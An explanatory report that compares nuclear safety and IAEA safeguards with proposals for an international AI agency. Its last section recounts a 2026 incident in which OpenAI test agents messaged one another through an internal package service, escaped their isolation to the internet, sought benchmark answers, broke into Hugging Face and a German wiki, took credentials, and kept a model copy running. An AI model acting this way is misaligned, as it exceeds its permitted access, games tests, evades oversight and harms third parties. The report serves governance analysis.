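Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation underestimates core damage frequency. The calculation multiplies the rate of initiating events by the share of time that the protections are out of order. This is correct only if initiating events are no more likely when the protections are out of order.

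Suppose that one grid failure in a hundred at the plant above comes with a flood that also disables both generators. Such a flood would happen once in 2,000 years and would hardly change the generators' average reliability, but the frequency of core damage from a loss of grid power would rise from 5 to 55 in a million. Similarly, one natural disaster knocked out both the grid and the generators at Fukushima.

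Analysts can model a flood as an initiating event in its own right, so Wortman and his co-authors go too far when they conclude that regulators should not use core damage frequency at all. The IAEA's 2024 guide to these calculations covers floods, earthquakes and failures with a common cause at length, although it leaves out sabotage. But analysts can include only the accidents they have thought of, which is a harder problem. They developed detailed models of fires after one at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A French study showed only around 1990 that a reactor at low power or shut down could, in some conditions, be about as risky as one at full power.

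The alternative is to count actual accidents. In 2012 Thomas Cochran, who also criticized the IAEA's significant quantities, counted six reactors with core damage in about 15,400 reactor-years, or roughly one per 2,600 reactor-years. They were Fermi 1 in Michigan, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives one per 3,850 reactor-years, still more than double the target rate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, notes that almost all such counts show the calculated risks to be far too low.

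The NRC objects that the counts treat every reactor as identical, although designs, sites and rules differ and operators have made major improvements after accidents. This is a fair objection to using the world average for a particular plant. But Japanese utilities now calculate frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a million reactor-years, and the industry has not run reactors long enough to confirm figures that low.

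Zheng and colleagues also warn that a target of one in 10,000 would give the Japanese utilities no reason to improve, because by their own estimates they already meet it by a wide margin. A target of one in a million might tempt the utilities to adjust their assumptions until they passed. Zheng and colleagues propose that the regulator set a ceiling on the risk to public health, and that each utility set a target below its own current estimate and revise it every ten years.

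### The scale from 0 to 7

After something goes wrong, officials grade it on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979; Windscale, UK, 1957 |
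| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellos, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A breach of operating limits |
| 0 | Deviation | An event with no safety significance |

Officials rate an event by its harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of defence in depth. Three Mile Island is rated level 5 because its core was severely damaged, although most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The fire at Vandellos harmed neither people nor the environment, but it is rated level 3, a near accident, because it disabled safety systems.

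Level 7, the top level, has no upper bound. Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the release from Chernobyl at 5,200 petabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, and the release from Fukushima at 770. Both accidents are rated level 7, although Chernobyl released almost seven times as much. The Hong Kong Observatory explains that ratings can also change as evidence comes in. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima at level 5, then raised it to 7 when they combined the releases from the three reactors.

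A rating carries no penalty. The IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* describes the scale as a tool for informing the public and advises against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries. The scale covers only the safety of civil activities, so a state that secretly moved plutonium into a bomb programme would not receive a rating for it.

### Who can shut a plant down?

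The company or public body that runs a plant has primary responsibility for its safety. In most IAEA member states, the law also assigns this responsibility to the operator, according to the World Association of Nuclear Operators' *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025). A national regulator licenses the plant, inspects it and can order changes.

National regulators require different levels of safety. Some states treat core damage targets as aims, while others treat them as strict limits. In the UK, a plant whose risk is above a fixed level must stop operating whatever the cost. Below that level, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The US NRC ignores cost when it enforces "adequate protection" of the public, but to require more, it must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the expense.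 France reviews its plants every ten years against the standards for modern ones, and its regulator can make upgrades a condition of further operation. Since Fukushima, Japan's regulator has been able to suspend a reactor that does not meet new standards. An old reactor could therefore be legal in one of these countries but need expensive work in another.

The IAEA can't overrule any of these regulators. It writes its safety standards by consensus, and most member states use them in their national rules. Outside the projects the agency assists, the standards are advisory, even the requirements worded with "shall". Its review teams visit plants, including new ones before they start operating, but have no power to close them.

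The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a binding treaty that states adopted in 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It came into force in 1996. Its members must have an independent regulator and a licensing system, assess the safety of their civil nuclear power plants, and prepare for emergencies. These duties are broad, and the treaty sets no maximum core damage frequency. Each member reports on how it meets these duties, and the others read the report, send questions and discuss it at a review meeting, normally every three years. The treaty does not provide for inspectors or sanctions. In 2015 members could not agree on a Swiss proposal to amend the treaty with stricter requirements on preventing radioactive releases, so they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

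Safeguards have much greater legal force than the Convention. A state that violates its safeguards agreement can be referred to the Security Council, whereas under the Convention a state that runs a reactor badly can expect critical questions from other governments.

A body with the power to inspect AI developers for safety, as OpenAI's leaders proposed, would therefore have more authority over safety than the IAEA has. If it could also stop the release of a model, it would resemble the NRC or the French regulator more than the IAEA, except that it would operate across borders. Safeguards place duties on governments, but operators do most of the work of nuclear safety, and private companies lead in AI. The body would have to deal with those companies, so governments would have to let an outside body judge their own companies' engineering.

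Supporters of such a body could reply that states had less reason to demand entry to one another's reactors, because a meltdown does most of its damage near the plant, while a dangerous AI system could do harm anywhere. This argument has some merit, but even after Chernobyl's fallout crossed many borders, governments agreed only to report to one another and answer questions.

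## How did states agree on the nuclear line, and what happened when it was crossed?

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted a plan to prevent a race to build more. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the five consultants who wrote most of it. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the science. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published that March, divides nuclear work into dangerous activities, which only an international authority would carry out, and safe ones, which countries and companies could pursue freely.

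### Safe and dangerous activities in 1946

Lilienthal's panel called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small alterations, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough good-quality plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon itself.

| Dangerous: international authority only | Safe: open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
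| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors with "denatured" fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Large power reactors with denatured fuel, under some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

A safe activity had to be physically unable to contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended and with very little supervision. The panel was least sure about the large power reactors, but accepted them because a country that seized the fuel from one might need two or three years to make a few bombs. These reactors would also depend on the authority's own plants for fuel. The fuel plants would produce electricity as a by-product, so the authority would generate about half of the world's atomic power.

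The panel had considered letting countries run the dangerous plants themselves under international inspection, which is roughly how IAEA safeguards work today. It rejected the idea because it expected inspection to cause irritation, suspicion and deceit. An authority that ran the plants and did its own research would also know the technology well enough to recognise misuse. The panel expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the technology changed, and thought an agency could deserve confidence only if it could redraw that line.

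### How denaturing held up

Denaturing means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, so that the material still works as reactor fuel but is hard to use in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two isotopes because they react in the same way.

Press discussion of the plan made denaturing sound safer than it was. Within two weeks, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, wrote a correction that the Department of State (1946) released. They wrote that a control system based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had a plant, it might need only months. Denaturing therefore helped only if someone could make sure no such plant existed.

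The idea has held up fairly well for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is uranium-235 heavily diluted with uranium-238, so the IAEA allows a year to detect its loss instead of a month. But removing the denaturant has become easier since 1946. The panel expected this to require complex installations and a large effort, though not on the scale of the enormous plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Modern centrifuges need far less space than the methods of that time, and Iran put one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain.

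Denaturing failed for plutonium. The denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It makes a bomb harder to design, but in 1962 the US successfully tested one with reactor-grade plutonium. The IAEA now applies its 8 kg figure to almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority and added punishments for countries that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto these punishments. The US would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect.

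Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks before working out the controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up its bomb project while the US still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the US to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

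The Soviet government also objected to losing its veto, its main protection in a UN where the US usually had a majority. Neither side did much to earn trust. Stalin had made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and the US tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

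Acheson and Lilienthal disliked Baruch's clause on punishment, which gave the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse. Their original version probably would not have succeeded either, since it also put Soviet uranium mines under a foreign authority.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has proposed a similar plan for AI. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes his proposed "island," where a joint international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence. Countries would have to ban such research everywhere else and detect anyone who broke the ban. As in 1946, the leading country would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure that its rivals had stopped.

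### Twenty-five years to a general rule

The IAEA's founders wanted to spread nuclear technology, and at first the agency had little to inspect. Its first safeguards, in 1959, covered about three tonnes of uranium that Canada supplied for a Japanese research reactor. The first general rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal power. The agency's board extended them to larger reactors in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

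These rules covered particular items, so a country could buy a safeguarded reactor and build another that inspectors could not enter. A supplier could also accept a promise of peaceful use instead of requiring inspections. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on such a promise, without IAEA safeguards.

The NPT closed this gap for members without nuclear weapons by putting all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. Countries began signing it in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. Governments then had to negotiate what inspectors could do. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would slow down their plants and leak trade secrets, while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states escaped inspection. The model agreement of 1971, INFCIRC/153, therefore limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points"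 and concentrated on material the state had declared. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992.

Lilienthal's panel thought that mining uranium, enriching it and extracting plutonium were all too dangerous for any single country. The line that countries finally accepted allows an NPT member to do all three, as long as it declares the material and does not use it for explosives. Inspectors at an enrichment plant are therefore checking a legal activity that could supply a bomb programme within weeks.

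### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings there and at sites the inspectors had never seen.

The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council made Iraq accept inspections anywhere in the country as a condition of the ceasefire. An Iraqi defector gave information to the US, and American laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The US had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned them. Iraq had also secretly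 put uranium into a safeguarded reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, and inspectors spent the following years dismantling its nuclear weapons programme. In March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The US and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American search teams found no revived programme either.

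Iraq had shown that a country's nuclear material accounts could balance while it ran a large secret nuclear programme. The IAEA began using some new methods under its existing powers, such as wiping surfaces at declared plants to collect stray particles. Other methods needed new legal authority, so the Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts a protocol must also report on its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings. But the protocol is voluntary, and a state planning to cheat has a reason not to sign.

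### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its plant at Yongbyon and sent the dust to laboratories.

Chemists can work out when plutonium was extracted. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the extraction was. The dust from Yongbyon pointed to extractions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, though the samples could not show how much more.

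The US also gave the IAEA satellite photographs of what looked like two hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspections.

The Security Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. The US then negotiated a deal, signed in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the US accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

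### Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Dair Alzour, Syria, in September 2007. The IAEA had not known that it might be a reactor. The US published its evidence seven months later, and ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, criticised Israel and the US for not sharing their evidence before the bombing.

By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused them a second visit. In May 2011, the IAEA concluded from the samples, satellite images and information from other governments that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Four years after the air strike stopped the project, the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

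### Iran up to June 2025

An exiled opposition group disclosed in 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors went there the next year and found particles of highly enriched uranium, many of which turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts. Iran had also hidden uranium imports and years of experiments. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused.

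In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring, and the UN lifted most of its sanctions. The US left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" (an unbroken record) of Iran's centrifuge production and stocks and would not be able to restore it.

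On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against and 11 abstained, according to the Reuters report on MyJoyOnline. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb or of diverting the uranium it had declared.

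The declared uranium was nevertheless a greater worry. Euronews (2025) reported the IAEA's estimate that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This is slightly too high if some of the uranium was below 60 percent. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg, about three-quarters of a significant quantity, since the IAEA's previous report in May. By the stricter limit of 3 kg that Cochran and Paine proposed, the stock would come to 88 significant quantities. Bomb designers would normally want uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but enriching it to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

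### Iran after the strikes

Iran responded to the Board's finding by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. It declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the US later joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran has not disclosed what happened to the highly enriched uranium.

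UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual clause in the 2015 deal. Once France, Germany and the UK had complained of a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that decision. Six older resolutions came back into force, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) notes, and they again require Iran to stop enriching uranium. Russia and China reject the return of the sanctions. The clause prevented permanent members from using a veto to block the sanctions, which was possible only because all five had agreed to it ten years earlier.

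By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). That month, the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate fully, and Iran cancelled an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The US and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA stopped all its field work in Iran that month because of the conflict, and resumed only in early June, with an inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026).

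The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reported a vote of 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto new sanctions, so action by the Council is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, speaking on state television, blamed any "non-compliance" on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks help explain why inspectors can't enter the bombed sites, but they can't explain the Board's finding of June 2025, which came the day before the first strike and concerned conduct going back to 2019.

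The IAEA's latest report went to member states on 13 November 2026. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only Bushehr, the least worrying site in Iran because it runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Inspectors can't verify the condition of the bombed plants or Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, which they should normally check every month but have not seen for 17 months. They also don't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

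Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring couldn't go ahead while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The US, Britain, France and Germany replied that the IAEA saw no technical obstacle to a visit.

### Is the IAEA a failed model?

A critic could point out that the IAEA missed Iraq's programme and Syria's reactor, that North Korea has the bomb, and that Iran has enough uranium for more than ten bombs that nobody outside the country can account for. Defenders reply that the IAEA's job is to detect violations and that it never had the power to punish them. Wasil agrees that enforcement depends on the most powerful countries.

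The record since 1993 supports the defenders on enforcement. The table gives the Board's votes when it found a state in non-compliance.

| Finding | For | Against | Abstained | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | A request to reconsider; sanctions only in 2006 |
| Iran, 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | None |
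| Iran, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Old sanctions restored under the 2015 deal; no new ones by mid-November 2026 |

Wasil finds the same pattern with chemical weapons. The organisation that polices the ban on them suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council blocked tougher measures.

Detection worked only in part. In North Korea, inspectors' samples exposed a false declaration within months. But the first warning of Iraq's full programme came from the Gulf War and a defector, that of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz from exiles, and that of Syria's reactor from foreign intelligence. The IAEA has been much better at testing what states declare than at finding what they hide, even though the Additional Protocol was meant to correct this. It has also been valuable as a check on claims made by others, as in 2003, when its inspectors correctly contradicted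 American and British claims about Iraq's nuclear programme.

Inspections may also have deterred cheating, though that is hard to prove. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, and North Korea is the only one that joined the NPT and then built a bomb. American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme probably also helped limit the spread.

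Governments that lost patience with this system have used force, and in Iran this made detection harder. Before June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but now it can't locate the material. Other states may also conclude that declaring a site reveals its location to potential attackers. Iran has reminded the IAEA to keep its information confidential, and has complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government that had to declare its largest AI data centres would have similar worries.

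Wasil suggests a more modest standard for AI: whether an agreement lasts long enough for people to learn how to build superintelligence safely. He doesn't expect countries to comply forever, and thinks a joint laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do this work. By that standard, even North Korea was a partial success. For eight years its plutonium plants stood idle, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in storage under the IAEA's watch. When North Korea broke the seals in December 2002, the IAEA told the world within days, but no government stopped North Korea from extracting the plutonium.

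## Is there agreement on which AI activity is unsafe?

Governments name much the same AI harms from one declaration to the next, but they have agreed to forbid almost nothing and have no common test for violations. An international AI agency would need agreement on which harms to prevent, which activities to forbid or license, and how to tell when someone has broken the rules. Governments had agreement of this kind on nuclear safeguards. They shared a fear of more countries getting the bomb, they had a rule that nuclear material must stay in peaceful use, and inspectors had a way to test whether it did. When North Korea broke the IAEA's seals in December 2002, governments argued about how to respond, but few of them doubted that it mattered.

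### The harms that governments name

In November 2023, Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Next Web's *World-first AI safety deal exposes agenda set in Silicon Valley, critics say* reported that 28 countries and the EU signed the resulting declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

Ministers who met in Seoul six months later were more specific, describing two severe risks. One was a model that gives real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and the other was a model that can evade human oversight. Two more statements followed in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Finland and Norway led the first, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its text and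 signatories. The second is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Statement | Main harms named | Governments that signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology; problems of control; disinformation | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China |
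| Finland and Norway's call, September 2026 | AI systems that get around test safeguards and break into real systems | 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, India |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, UK | US, China, Germany, India |

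The US and China both signed only the Bletchley Declaration. The launch list of the Finnish-Norwegian call included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but none from the five nuclear-weapon states. The call stayed open to further endorsements, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Nine companies signed the Paris Declaration alongside the nine governments. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not Google or Meta.

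Neither of the two leading AI powers has signed the recent wording, but a missing signature doesn't prove that a government disputes the harm. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), an account of that week's UN debates, Anthony Aguirre reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. A president can refuse such a scheme and still want to keep AI from helping terrorists make a virus.

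Scientists have had a wider forum since August 2025, when the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) explains that its members may record scientific agreement and disagreement but may not prescribe policy. They also cover only non-military AI. In the report, published in July 2026, they wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw. They also wrote that policymakers need solid evidence to write good rules but can't get it as fast as the technology changes, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

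Experts disagree about how severe the consequences of losing control of AI could be. In a brief that September, the panel reported that some consider human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely, and it gave no estimate of its own. By contrast, the scientists behind the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan disagreed about politics, but they all knew roughly what a few kilograms of plutonium would do to a city.

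### What campaigners would forbid

In September 2025, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed an open letter asking governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. Semafor thought neither the US nor China was likely to act on the letter.

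The organisers did not commit to any particular red line. CoinGeek lists the examples they gave: bans on giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on social scoring and mass surveillance, and on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. An open list makes it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it does not settle what kind of agency would be needed. A ban on social scoring, for example, concerns how governments treat their citizens, and an inspector in an AI company's data centre could do little to enforce it.

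Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both backed a statement that called AI risk a global priority. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, they did not endorse a later letter that called for binding rules. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the letter's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it called for.

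A month after the red lines letter, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and stricter demand for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, repeated the demand after the 2026 break-ins in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

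Superintelligence is a result, though, and regulators have to forbid activities. Lilienthal's panel could list mining, enrichment and plutonium extraction as dangerous activities because physicists knew the steps that lead to a bomb. Developers don't know in advance which training run, if any, would produce a superintelligent system, so a ban would also have to cover some earlier activity, and the signatories did not say which.

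Aguirre wants every country to require companies to get a licence before developing an AI system and another before releasing it. He also wants countries to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies already use AI to write code, so inspectors would need to know how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement, but Aguirre does not specify this in his statement.

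Another proposal came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort agents into levels by how much control the user gives up. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. This limit is closer to something an engineer could check, because it concerns how the agent is built. But an agent can escape the limits its developers set, as Hugging Face learned in 2026.

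Governments have been more cautious than any of these campaigners. The leaders who joined Finland and Norway asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and for independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks, but did not say which test results should prevent a release. Even the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), whose signatories compare AI with nuclear weapons, calls for restraint in the "most destabilizing applications" without naming them.

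In the most concrete promise so far, developers that signed the Paris Declaration committed to having fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An outside engineer could test this by asking for a shutdown and timing it. The commitment resembles the requirement that a reactor have a working emergency shutdown system, so it is closer to nuclear safety than to nuclear safeguards.

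### The missing test

At Seoul in 2024, governments promised to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models (Klovig Skelton, 2024, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, Computer Weekly). The ministers said the criteria "may include" a model's capabilities and limitations, its safeguards, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the setting in which people use it, and "other relevant risk factors". Klovig Skelton found that the statement lacked detail. Two governments could apply these criteria correctly to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

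Sixteen companies promised at the same summit to set their own limits, so each developer would set the standard it had to meet.

Countries still had no shared thresholds in July 2026, when Guterres opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He spoke of what would follow "when countries align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility" (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). The leaders who joined Finland and Norway in September wanted an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they named no thresholds. In November the signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. Nuclear officials have used a common scale from 0 to 7 for this since 1990.

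### The breach of Hugging Face

These ideas can be applied to a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its newest research models could break into software. It ran the models as agents on isolated virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both restrictions failed. In May, agents began leaving files for one another on an internal service for downloading software packages, using it as a message board. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. Many of the agents were working on tasks from a hacking test. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents started to look for the answers elsewhere. In July they broke into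 Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and collected passwords and keys.

The break-in did not even help the agents cheat. Many already had the correct answer to their task, but had read online that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own version of the program did not check this.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Other victims came to light later, including a German programming site that agents took over and used to post more than 18,000 messages, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026).

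Everyone who has written about the breach calls it a failure, but they disagree about what failed. OpenAI first treated it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A misaligned model acts on goals that conflict with what its developers intended. OpenAI also calls the breach a "warning shot" and admits that it had not applied its usual protections to these tests.

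The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave its account of the breach on 21 September. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes it as one of the clearest real warnings so far of how humans could lose control of AI. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

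Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, attribute 64 days of operational failures to managers' decisions and see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet on 26 May and did not stop them. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue. After agents had gained administrator access to the internal service, OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July it found the last active copy of a model still running. The Brandt School's analysis, *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox*, takes a related view, calling containment "an infrastructure problem".

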